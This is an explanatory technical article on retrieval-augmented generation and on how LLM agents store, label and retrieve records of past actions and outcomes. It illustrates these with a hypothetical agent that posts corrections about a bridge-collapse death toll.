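# Retrieval-augmented generation with action–outcome memory in LLM agents

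## Retrieval, agents and the two things an agent can look up

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages in a collection of text that bear on a question, and a large language model (LLM) uses the best of them to write its answer. An LLM agent is a model that works in steps. It runs a search, opens a page or posts a message, reads the result, and then chooses what to do next. Some agents search two collections. The evidence store holds documents about the world, such as a web index or a news archive. The experience store holds the agent's records of past tasks, what it did in each and how it turned out. The two stores are good for different things, which is easy to forget because the same software can search both.

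In a hypothetical example, an agent writes short, sourced corrections under social media posts about a bridge collapse. Journalists first report 4 deaths, later articles give 7, and officials then correct the figure to 6. All three numbers stay online in articles that share most of their wording, and people keep posting all three. The agent has to work out which figure is current when it writes. It also has a file of corrections it posted after earlier accidents, including a few it later had to withdraw.

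### What a model knows without looking anything up

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stop changing when training ends, so this knowledge ends at a date called the training cutoff. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives yesterday's news as an example of information after the cutoff. Training the model further on new text is a poor remedy because the owners of closed models do not release the weights, training costs more as the amount of text grows, and the extra training can damage the model's existing abilities.

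The cutoff is also hard to determine. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test built to locate it, found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly one for each stage of training. It also describes models that date their own cutoff too early while inventing events from long after the real one. So an agent cannot rely on the model to detect when a question is beyond its knowledge.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured how much a passage helps in that situation. It put 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026 to six models whose cutoffs came before those events. When the models had nothing to read and were told to abstain if they could not answer, they got between 1.3% and 10.0% right. With a passage containing the correct answer, they got between 71.6% and 86.9% right. These figures measure reading and not searching, since another model wrote the passages and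 the test supplied them. When the passage contained a planted false answer, the same models repeated it between 71.6% and 94.1% of the time. The six models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have later cutoffs, but today's events still fall after them.

### Fabricated claims

A fabricated claim is a factual statement that the model makes without support from its sources or from reality. For example, an agent fabricates a death toll if it writes that 9 people died when no report gives that number.

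Researchers more often use the word "hallucination", which has had two meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning changed. In research on translation and summarisation, a hallucination was text that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once people began asking models questions without attaching a document, the word came to mean text that is false about the world. An agent that correctly guessed "6 dead" before anyone had published that figure would be hallucinating in the older sense but not in the newer one.

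Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who measures hallucination should state what counts as the true world, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Suppose the agent in the bridge example finds only the earliest article and writes "4 dead" after officials have settled on 6. That sentence is a hallucination if the latest official count takes precedence, but not if retrieved documents do. Under the definition above, the agent has made an error but has not fabricated anything, because a real article did give 4. A developer who mistook the error for a fabrication would look for a fault in the writing when the fault was in the search.

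*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a related distinction from Augenstein and colleagues. Judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, while judging hallucination only requires comparing the answer with the evidence the model was supposed to use. In the first hours after a collapse, there is no outside authority yet because officials are still counting. The answer can then only be checked against the evidence, by judging whether a passage, read fairly, establishes the claim.

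### The retrieval pipeline

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term RAG and built a system whose main steps are still in use.

Retrieval systems split documents into chunks before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each, because a whole article is too long to match against a question. Cutting at a fixed length is quick, but it can separate related facts. A news story may end up with the name of a bridge in one chunk and the death toll in the next. Tang and colleagues describe newer methods that use a model to find where the subject changes, or that run the whole document through a neural network before cutting it, so that each chunk keeps some context from the rest of the document.

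A neural network then embeds each chunk, turning it into a vector (a long list of numbers), and a companion network does the same to the question. Training adjusts the networks so that a question and a chunk that answers it get vectors with a high inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The system computes the chunk vectors once and stores them in an index, so when a question arrives, it only has to embed the question and find the chunks with the highest inner products.

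Ranking passages by the words they share with the query sometimes works better than ranking them by embedding. The standard formula for this older method is BM25. The method misses paraphrases ("fatalities" for "people killed") but does well on names. When Lewis and colleagues swapped BM25 into their system, it did better at checking factual claims, perhaps because those are full of names, and much worse at answering ordinary questions. Many systems now run both methods and merge the rankings, which seems right for a loosely worded question about a named bridge. Word matching may become somewhat more competitive when agents write the queries. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) cites a study of scientific search in which agents wrote such keyword-like queries that plain word matching could compete with embeddings.

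Some systems next use a slower model to reorder the candidates and drop the weak ones, because language models use long prompts less well than short ones. The system then puts the passages and the question in a single prompt, and the language model generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Lewis and colleagues wrote the process as a single probability:

$$p(y \mid x) \;\approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

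Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer *N* tokens long, and the sum runs over the *k* highest-ranked retrieved passages *z*. The retriever, with trained parameters *η*, gives each passage a weight *p<sub>η</sub>(z | x)*, which grows with the exponential of the inner product. *p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x, z, y<sub>1:i−1</sub>)* is the probability that the generator, with parameters *θ*, writes token *y<sub>i</sub>* given the question, that one passage and the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities over all the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer given the question and passage *z* alone. The sum then averages over the passages according to their weights. The result is approximate because it leaves out the millions of passages below the top *k*.

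In the bridge example, suppose the retriever returns two articles, an early one that reports 4 deaths, with weight 0.7, and a later one that reports 7, with weight 0.3. Given the early article, the generator assigns "4" a probability of 0.9 and "7" a probability of 0.02. Given the later one, it assigns them 0.05 and 0.9. The total for "4" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645, and for "7" it is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.284, so the system answers 4. The weight measures only how well a passage matches the question, and no term in the formula accounts for the passage's date or accuracy. The correct figure, 6, has almost no chance of being chosen because the article that contains it was not in the top *k*.

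Most current systems no longer compute this sum. According to Tang and colleagues, they put all the chosen passages into one prompt by default. Ranking then only determines which passages are included, and the model processes them together, so it has a chance to detect disagreements between articles.

The design was attractive because updating it requires no training. Lewis and colleagues showed this with a list of 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly using the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders using the 2018 copy. With the wrong copy, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The answers mostly followed the documents, but not entirely. On a standard set of search questions, the system was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage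 contained the answer. It drew those answers from its weights or from indirect clues, and a user couldn't tell them apart from answers that came from a passage.

### From one lookup to a loop

A system that searches once cannot recover from a bad query. If it searches for "bridge collapse death toll" and gets articles about a different bridge, it has to write from those. *ITER* (2026), a paper on search tools for agents, names WebGPT, ReAct and IRCoT as the systems that turned search into a step the model can repeat after examining the results.

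*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that later work most often copies. The model alternates between a written thought, an action and an observation. In the Wikipedia experiments, its three actions were to search for a page and get the first five sentences, to look up a phrase within that page, and to finish with an answer. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the prompt and affects the next action, for example by supplying new search terms after a search fails.

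In the bridge example, the agent might search for the bridge by name and find an article that gives 4 deaths. It notes that the article appeared soon after the collapse, searches for a later count and finds 7. It then searches for an official statement, finds the correction to 6, opens the statement to check the wording, and writes its post. The full sequence of actions and observations is a trajectory. *AgentIR* (2026) writes it in formal notation as a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, where each action is either a search or the final answer that ends the loop.

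The early results were mixed. With Google's PaLM-540B model, ReAct scored 60.9% on checking factual claims, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without search. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia pages, it scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues reviewed a sample of failures by hand and attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to write a better query. Both the model and the search tool were weak by present standards, but a loop only gives the model another chance to search, and the model still has to improve the query.

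In agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search, how to word the query and when to stop, based on what it has found so far. Searching several times is not enough to make a system agentic, as Tang and colleagues point out, because a fixed program can do that too. Developers increasingly train this behaviour by reinforcement learning, which rewards runs that end in a correct answer. Dong, Sharma and colleagues, in *From Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) to Agentic Deep Research*, list Gemini Deep Research, OpenAI Deep Research and Claude Research as products of this kind, and describe such agents as working for minutes to hours. Extra rounds of retrieval make answers slower. In one system that Tang and colleagues cite, a question took 0.35 seconds with no retrieval, 3.08 seconds with one retrieval and 27.18 seconds with several. Waiting half a minute is probably worthwhile when the question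 is about a death toll that has already changed twice.

In the agentic systems that Tang and colleagues examined, the agent chose what to retrieve from documents that somebody else had assembled beforehand, whereas an agent writes its own experience store.

### The evidence store and the experience store

Different papers use different names for the two stores. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, compares "knowledge memory" to a reference library and "experience memory" to a personal logbook of actions and feedback. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a working system that keeps facts about the outside world in one network and first-person entries about the agent's own actions in another. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues note that RAG has traditionally searched external sources, while agent memory comes from the agent's own activity. They add that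 the distinction has become less clear because both now use much the same indexes and search methods.

The technology is therefore a poor guide to which store is which, and it is better to ask what an entry can justify. A news report that quotes an official can support the claim that 6 people died. The report may be wrong, but it is testimony about the bridge, and a reader can open it and check. A record of a past correction is about the agent. Suppose that after an earlier accident the agent posted a death toll from the first article it found, then had to withdraw the post because the toll changed. The record of that correction is not evidence of how many people died this time, but the agent can learn from it to look for an official statement first and to put the time next to the figure.

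This holds even when the record concerns the same bridge. If the agent posted "4 dead" in the morning and saved the post, the record shows only that the agent posted that number. The agent has to go back to the reporting to find the number of deaths. It could mistake the saved post for evidence of the death toll, because a search for the toll may well rank the post, which is short and entirely on the subject, above any news article.

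Entries in the two stores are also verified differently. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) treats factual memory as true unless its source changes, in which case the system rereads the source. It treats experiential memory as inferred, and the agent verifies it through use. In the bridge example, the agent needs to reread an article whenever the newsroom updates it, and to test the habit of waiting for an official count on several stories. The survey describes the reference library as slow to change and independent of context, which fits an encyclopedia better than breaking news. On the day of the collapse, the evidence store changes by the hour, while the agent's working habits may not change.

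## What a record of an action and its outcome contains

A full entry in the experience store, or action–outcome record, is a triple:

$$e = (q, \tau, r)$$

Here *q* is the task, *τ* is the trajectory and *r* is the outcome label, a verdict on how the task turned out. Hu and colleagues write a trajectory as

$$\tau = (s_0, o_0, a_0, s_1, o_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the world at step *t*, *o<sub>t</sub>* is what the agent observes of it, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the action it takes, and *T* is the last step. An agent can save only the observations and the actions, because it has no direct access to the state. In the bridge example, the state includes the true number of dead, while the observations are articles that give 4 or 7.

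Suppose the agent posts a correction early in the afternoon, before officials have lowered the count to 6. By evening the record might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | A post from 13:10 puts the death toll at 4. Write a sourced correction if that is wrong. |
| Trajectory | 13:12: searched for the bridge by name and found a morning article that gives 4 and a noon article that gives 7. 13:14: opened the noon article, which quotes a rescue worker. 13:15: posted "Seven people died", with a link to the article. |
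| Outcome label | Blank until 18:40, when officials gave the toll as 6 and the agent withdrew the post. Then: failure. |

The agent reported the newest figure it could find and still failed. Whether it could have done better depends on whether an official count existed at 13:15, so the record would be much less useful without the times.

### The forms in which agents keep experience

Many agents store something shorter than the whole record. Hu and colleagues call the step that produces it memory formation, in which the agent extracts what may be useful later. The afternoon's record could take at least five forms:

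| Form | What the agent would keep |
|---|---|
| Full trajectory | Every search, article and post, with times, and the withdrawal |
| Reflection | "I relied on one article that quoted a rescue worker. Next time I should look for an official count." |
| Lesson from a comparison | "Corrections that named an official source stayed up. Corrections that gave a bare number often did not." |
| Workflow or skill | A procedure that checks official sites, then news sites, compares dates and adds the time of the count to the post |
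| Extracted fact | "The regional police publish casualty counts in the evening." |

Only a full trajectory lets a developer produce all the other kinds of record later, for instance after finding a better way to write lessons. But it is long, and most of it is irrelevant to the next task.

The 2023 system Reflexion made reflections popular. After a failed attempt, the model writes a comment on what went wrong and reads it before retrying the task. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory research, describes this as an alternative to updating the model's weights. The comment records a diagnosis without the evidence for it. If the agent blamed the newspaper for a number that the rescue service had issued, the comment would not reveal the mistake.

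ExpeL, published in 2024, draws lessons from successful and failed trajectories and applies them to new tasks. Comparing successes with failures helps because a step that appears in both cannot explain the difference by itself. The bridge agent searches for the bridge by name before both good and bad posts, so that search is probably not the problem. But a lesson such as "name an official source" leaves out how many cases supported it and whether the officials were wrong in any of them.

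Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, stores skills as executable code. According to Liang and colleagues, its library works like a dictionary, with an embedding of each skill's description as the key and the program as the value. Code records a procedure exactly but not the reasons for its steps. The agent can combine it with other skills without working out the steps again, but the code can break when the environment changes, for example when a website is redesigned. A workflow, which describes the steps in ordinary language, tolerates such changes better, but a model may not follow it exactly.

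Some agents store single facts extracted from their trajectories. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead for LLM Agents*, by Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, describes an agent that extracts "atomic facts", filters them for consistency with its predictions, and uses the rest to simulate possible moves before it acts. In several text-based environments, this agent earned more reward than agents built on ReAct or Reflexion. These facts don't preserve the order of events or the outcome. They also suit a world with fixed rules better than a changing news story. In one such story, "7 people died" was out of date within hours.

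Reflexion, ExpeL and Voyager are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use the first two as baselines. Later systems combine these forms or give them more structure. Liang and colleagues present ReasoningBank as a successor to ExpeL. Like ExpeL, it writes strategies from successes and failures, and it uses extra computation while the agent is running to improve them. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides experience into four parts: knowledge of the field, constraints learned from failures, templates for skills, and an ordering of past cases from easy to hard. On all six kinds of complex technical task tested, this method matched or beat every alternative, including a version of the agent that received only general rules, but each kind of task had only 15 samples.

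*LiveMACE* (2026), a test of trading agents, has the agent write each lesson as a condition, an observation and a rule. In the bridge example, the condition might be that officials are still counting, the observation that the reported toll fell from 7 to 6, and the rule to give the source and time of any count. Writing down the condition keeps some of the information about when the lesson applies, which a bare lesson leaves out.

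### Where the outcome label comes from

All these forms depend on a correct outcome label, since an agent that mistakes a failure for a success will record the wrong lesson. The label can come from an automatic test, a person, a later event or another model.

An automatic test is the fastest way to label an outcome, and it gives a result almost at once. In a board game, the rules determine who won. In Ma and colleagues' system, software scans the execution logs for timeouts, crashes, blank outputs, loops and badly formatted data, and turns what it finds into advice such as rechecking the format of a field. The same log always gets the same label, but the labels are biased toward whatever the developer thought to test. A program could check that the link in the bridge agent's post opens and that the article contains the number in the post. The afternoon post would pass, but so would an evening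 post that reported 4 deaths and linked to the morning article.

People can judge qualities that are hard to test for, such as whether a correction is clear and fair. But they may take hours or days to respond, many posts would get no rating, and two people can disagree about the same post. Raters on social media also choose what to rate, and some would mark a correction down because they dislike what it implies about the company that built the bridge. *Live-Evo* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that adds an experience only after a statistically significant improvement. It relies on frequent feedback from real events and, according to the paper, may not suit settings where feedback is sparse or subjective, as ratings of corrections are likely to be.

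A later event, such as the end of a trade or the result of an election, is harder to argue with. The agent has to wait for it, and a single event is a noisy guide to the quality of a decision. Chang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastCompass*, score forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

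Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability given to outcome *k*, and *y<sub>k</sub>* is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance that officials will lower the bridge toll. It scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if they do and 0.98 if they don't. Even if 70% was the right probability given the evidence, the agent will get the worse score three times in ten. An agent that wrote a lesson after each bad score would therefore often revise forecasts that were already sound.

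Noise is worse when one event affects every decision. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) studied investment agents that credit a remembered experience when the decision that used it turns out well. On any date, the outcome depends mostly on whether the market rose or fell. Across four benchmark settings, the credit an experience received had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the risk-adjusted return of a portfolio split equally among all assets, but only −0.03 to 0.11 with what the experience had changed in the decision. In effect, the agents were learning which experiences they had happened to retrieve before a rally. News has similar shocks. If officials revise a toll after the agent has posted five careful corrections, all five will fail.

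The choice of which event counts as the outcome can also introduce bias. *TradeWar* (2026) tests agents that negotiate trade agreements and record the counterpart, the proposed terms, whether both sides signed, and feedback after settlement. A signature comes early but may change nothing, so the outcome score combines valid execution of the deal, progress toward the agent's target, and the effect on the economy. The agent's reflections include a category called the "superficial agreement trap". The bridge agent would fall into the same trap if it counted every successful upload as a successful correction.

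When no test or event is available, developers often use another model to judge the outcome. Memento, a 2025 agent that stores past cases, labels them this way. A judging model is fast and can score almost any task, but its verdicts may vary between runs. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, criticise benchmarks whose judges confuse good reasoning with plausible-looking reasoning. A judge can also make the same errors as the agent. If it had read the same two articles at 13:15, it would probably have settled on 7 and marked the post as correct. An action wrongly labelled a success is then hard to remove from memory, and the agent may keep copying it.

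### A trading agent that fills in its results later

Trading agents are a clear example of storing decisions with their results, because every trade eventually has a measurable profit or loss. In *FinCon* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an early example, several analyst models each read one kind of source, and a manager model decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The manager stores its actions, the profits and losses from earlier training rounds, and its current beliefs about what drives returns. After each round, another model compares the two latest rounds, explains why one made more money, and uses that explanation to edit the prompts.

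In an eight-month test, FinCon returned 25.1% on Google's stock with these belief updates and lost 11.9% without them. On a portfolio of three stocks, it returned 113.8% with the updates and 28.4% without them. The evidence is thin, because the comparison covers only two single stocks and one portfolio over one period. The test period also ended in June 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo, the model FinCon used, so the model's training data may have included how these stocks performed. Wu and colleagues found that models could recall market returns from before their training cutoffs but hardly any from after them. Both versions of FinCon used the same model, so this would not by itself explain the gap between them, but it makes the returns a poor guide to what the agent would earn in a live market.

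*TrustTrade* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) handles the delay more carefully. When the agent trades, it saves the action, the number of shares, the price and the value of the portfolio. It leaves the results blank and fills them in after 1, 7, 14, 28, 90, 180 and 360 days, so that no future price can leak into an earlier decision. The return after *h* days is

$$R_{t,h} = 100 \cdot \frac{(P_{t+h} - P_t)\, d_t\, n_t}{V_t}$$

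where *P<sub>t</sub>* is the price on day *t*, *d<sub>t</sub>* is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of shares and *V<sub>t</sub>* is the value of the portfolio before the trade.

Suppose an agent with a portfolio worth $10,000 buys 20 shares at $100. If the price is $105 after 7 days, the portfolio's return is 1%. If it is $90 after 28 days, the return is −2%, so the record contains both a success and a failure for the same purchase. TrustTrade keeps both results and has one model write a reflection on the shorter periods and another on the longer ones. It also records whether returns have been rising or falling over recent trades, which reduces the influence of any single result.

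Li and colleagues tested the agent on three technology stocks. In the first quarter of 2024, adding the memory and reflections reduced the largest fall in the portfolio's value but also slightly reduced returns. The team also ran the agent on live data from January 1 to February 18, 2026. At the end of those seven weeks, the fields for results after 90 days or longer would still have been blank for every trade made during the run. An agent may therefore have to act for months on short-term results alone.

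The bridge agent could use the same design. It would save each correction with blank fields for the outcome after an hour, a day and a week, and fill them in as officials update the toll. The agent should learn a different lesson from a post that was right after an hour but wrong after a day than from one that was wrong immediately.

### Working out which step earned the result

Even an accurate label applies to the whole trajectory, so the agent still has to learn which actions to repeat. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The simplest solution is to give every step the final label. For the afternoon post, the search that found the newer article would then get the same negative label as posting a bare number from a single source, even though the search was a good step.

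Rada and Lisý built an agent called REAPER to divide the credit more finely, and tested it on tic-tac-toe. The game is a convenient test because a program can calculate the best moves exactly and two perfect players always draw. The agent used GPT-5 nano, a small model that still makes mistakes at the game. After each game, the model judges whether each of its moves was sound when played, and whether it helped, hurt or made no difference to the result. A sound move in a lost game can therefore remain in the store as an example to follow. After every 20 games, the model condenses these judgements into about 20 general rules, which it reads before each later move.

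Each run had 100 learning games in five blocks, with 50 test games after each block and no learning during the tests. The opponent played perfectly, so a draw was the best possible result. Rada and Lisý repeated every version ten times:

| Version | Draws after learning |
|---|---|
| Direct adaptation of Memento, with the final result copied to every move | 0% |
| Improved baseline, with the final result copied to every move | 81.8% |
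| REAPER with judgements of each move but no rules | 82.6% |
| REAPER with judgements and rules | 86.8% |

Most of those games ended because the agent produced an invalid move or text that the software could not read, so the zero has little to do with credit assignment. The improved baseline fixed these faults and is the fairer comparison. Full REAPER beat it by 5 percentage points, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.018), and used fewer tokens per move. Almost all of that gain appeared only when the agent also had the rules. Without them, judging each move separately raised the draw rate by less than one point. The judgements may still be necessary, because the model writes the rules from them, but the experiment did not test rules written from the final results alone.

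REAPER also depends on a model to judge individual steps. The rules of tic-tac-toe determine the final result, but GPT-5 nano, the same model that played the moves badly, decides which of them deserve credit for it. Stronger models need little of this help in such a small game. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 of its games against the perfect opponent without any memory. Rada and Lisý leave open whether the method works in longer games or when the agent has incomplete information, as it always does with news.

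To locate the error, Chang and colleagues' ForecastCompass has the model work through a forecasting question again once the answer is known, using the later evidence. It compares the new reasoning with the original and lists the factors that the first attempt missed or overused, along with any overconfidence. Before revising the store, it looks for problems that recur across questions, because one surprising result may be a fluke.

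On the Prophet Arena benchmark, GPT-5-mini had an average Brier score of 0.150 without memory, 0.150 with Reflexion-style reflections, and 0.075 with ForecastCompass. On FutureX, the scores were 0.241, 0.203 and 0.187. The Reflexion-style method also used the outcomes, so the outcomes alone do not explain ForecastCompass's improvement. When the model without memory answered the Prophet Arena questions again with evidence from after the events, it scored 0.109, still worse than ForecastCompass had scored in advance. Chang and colleagues suggest that hindsight can make the model overconfident. An explanation written after an event may therefore be wrong even when the outcome label is right.

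MemTrial replaces explanation with an experiment. Its aim is to find which remembered experiences improved a decision. For each decision, the agent retrieves four experiences and writes eight drafts, each with a different subset of the four in its prompt. When the market result is known, the contribution of experience *j* is

$$c_j = \text{mean}\{U(S) : j \in S\} - \text{mean}\{U(S) : j \notin S\}$$

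where *S* is the subset of experiences used in a draft and *U(S)* is the risk-adjusted return that the draft would have earned. Suppose the market rises sharply and the four drafts with a certain experience would have earned 5.2% on average, against 5.0% for the four without it. Ordinary credit would give the experience 5.2%, nearly all of it due to the market. The comparison gives it 0.2 percentage points.

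To check the method, Wu and colleagues planted experiences of known quality in a simulation that used real prices. In one typical setting, after ten simulated years, MemTrial's estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the experiences' true quality, compared with 0.08 for ordinary credit. On two real-market benchmarks, however, the estimates almost never predicted which experiences would help on later dates, and the agent relied on them for at most 0.6% of its decisions. The rest of the time it stayed close to an equal split among the assets, which no model-based method beat on those benchmarks.

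The method needs eight times as many model calls as a single draft, and it works only when the agent can score drafts it never used. An investor can do this because prices are public and a small trade hardly moves them. The bridge agent could score accuracy by writing one draft with its record of a past withdrawal and one without, then comparing both with the final official count. But this comparison would not show how readers would have rated the draft it did not post.

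## Choosing which past cases to show the agent

An experience store soon holds more records than fit in a prompt, so the agent needs a rule for choosing a few. The simplest rule selects records from the tasks most similar to the current one. Other rules also take into account how recent or important a record is, or how often it has helped before.

### Similarity alone

The agent embeds the new task, compares it with the embeddings of past tasks, and takes the *K* nearest:

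$$\text{Read}(s, M) = \underset{(s_i, a_i, r_i) \in M}{\text{TopK}} \; \frac{\phi(s) \cdot \phi(s_i)}{\lVert \phi(s) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(s_i) \rVert}$$

Here *s* is the current task, *M* is the store, and *s<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>i</sub>* are the task, action and result in record *i*. The embedding network is *φ*, and the fraction is the cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in the simpler version of its agent. The rule relies on an assumption from case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI, that similar problems have similar solutions. It needs no training and works as soon as the store has a few records, but the result *r<sub>i</sub>* has no effect on the ranking.

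Retrieving trajectories by similarity can also work less well as the store fills up. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents learn in ten environments, including web shopping, data analysis and simulated housework. With GPT-4o-mini, an agent that retrieved by similarity scored 39.2% on average at the end, compared with 28.8% without memory. However, its scores on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 7.0% since it learned them. The losses were smaller with two other models. Their own method groups trajectories by procedure and shows the agent only examples from the current environment, along with general skills drawn from each group. With this method, scores on earlier tasks rose by 5.7%.

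### Adding recency and importance

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes 25 simulated characters in a small town, each with a log of what it has seen and done. The system decides which entries to put in a character's prompt by adding three signals:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

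Relevance is cosine similarity. Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the entry, so it halves in about six days. A language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the system saves the entry. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8. The system rescales each signal so that the lowest entry gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then gives all three a weight of 1.

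According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. It suits a character who needs to recall yesterday's conversation but is a questionable guide to which actions work. If the bridge agent rated its afternoon post at 13:15, the rating could not reflect the withdrawal at 18:40. The scheme also measures recency from the last retrieval, so a record the agent keeps using stays near the top even if it keeps leading to mistakes.

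### Learning which cases help

Memento addresses this by treating the choice of a case as an action that the agent can learn from its results. The language model itself does not change. The probability that the agent takes action *a* is

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\, p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

where *μ(c | s, M)* is the probability of retrieving case *c*, and *p*<sub>LLM</sub>*(a | s, c)* is the probability that the model takes action *a* after reading it. The formula has the same shape as Lewis and colleagues' formula for RAG, with cases in place of passages. Here the agent learns the retrieval probabilities *μ* from the outcomes of its tasks.

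To do so, it estimates a quantity *Q(s, M, c)*, the total reward it can expect if it retrieves case *c* in situation *s*. An agent that always took the case with the highest *Q* would never find out whether its other estimates were wrong. Soft Q-learning therefore adds a bonus for variety, with weight *α*, and the best retrieval rule becomes

$$\mu^*(c \mid s, M) = \frac{e^{Q_c/\alpha}}{\sum_{j \in M} e^{Q_j/\alpha}}$$

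Here *Q<sub>c</sub>* is short for *Q(s, M, c)*, and the sum runs over every case *j* in the store. A small *α* makes the agent choose the best case almost every time, and a large one spreads its choices more evenly. After each step, the agent updates its estimate:

$$Q(s, M, c) \leftarrow Q(s, M, c) + \eta \Big[ r + \gamma\, \alpha \log \sum_{c' \in M'} \exp\!\big(Q(s', M', c')/\alpha\big) - Q(s, M, c) \Big]$$

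The reward is *r*, and *s′* and *M′* are the next situation and the updated store. The term with the logarithm is the value of being in that next situation, and *γ*, a number below 1, discounts it because it lies in the future. The bracket is therefore the gap between what the agent now expects and what it expected before, and the learning rate *η* sets how much of the gap to close. (The paper leaves out the division by *α* in this update, which makes no difference when *α* is 1.)

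The research agent that Zhou and colleagues built uses a simpler version. It retrieves cases only for planning and treats each plan as one decision that succeeds (*r* = 1) or fails (*r* = 0), so the future term disappears. A small neural network then estimates the probability that the agent will succeed in situation *s* after seeing case *c*. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,r \log Q(s, c) - (1 - r) \log\big(1 - Q(s, c)\big)$$

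If the network predicted a 90% chance of success, the penalty is 0.11 when the agent succeeds and 2.30 when it fails. The agent then shows the model the *K* cases with the highest *Q*. This makes its choices predictable but loses the variety called for in the theory, so the agent may never again select a good case that had a low early estimate.

With GPT-4.1 as the planner, Memento scored 79.4% on the private test set of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take many steps and several tools. Case memory added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on types of tasks the agent had not learned from. These gains are relative to having no case memory, so they do not measure how much learning *Q* improves on ranking cases by similarity.

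### Three records for the bridge agent

Suppose the bridge agent has to answer a new post about the death toll and can show the model one of three records. The agent has used each record to guide later tasks and counted the successes.

| Record | Similarity | Successes | Estimated success rate | Similarity × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge collapse: posted the toll from the newest article, then withdrew the post | 0.95 | 1 of 6 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
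| Motorway bridge collapse: quoted the official count and its time | 0.85 | 7 of 8 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Bridge closure after a flood: quoted the road authority's notice | 0.60 | 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The estimated rate is (successes + 1) / (uses + 2), so two lucky successes don't produce a rate of 1. Similarity alone selects the footbridge record, whose original post failed and which has helped only once since. The *Generative Agents* score might also select it if the agent retrieved it recently. The raw success rate selects the flood record, which is unrelated to casualties. Multiplying similarity by the estimated rate selects the motorway record.

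Suppose the agent used these products as the *Q* values in Memento's retrieval rule. With *α* = 0.1, it would choose the motorway record 90% of the time, the flood record 9% and the footbridge record 1%. With *α* = 1, the shares would be 41%, 33% and 26%, which is a lot of experimenting for an agent that posts in public.

Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents*, use a fuller version of this product to rank procedures:

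$$\text{EU}_i = \text{Rel}_i \, \frac{a_i}{a_i + b_i} \, R_{\max} \;-\; \text{Risk}_i \, \frac{b_i}{a_i + b_i} \, C_{\text{fail}} \;+\; \lambda H_i$$

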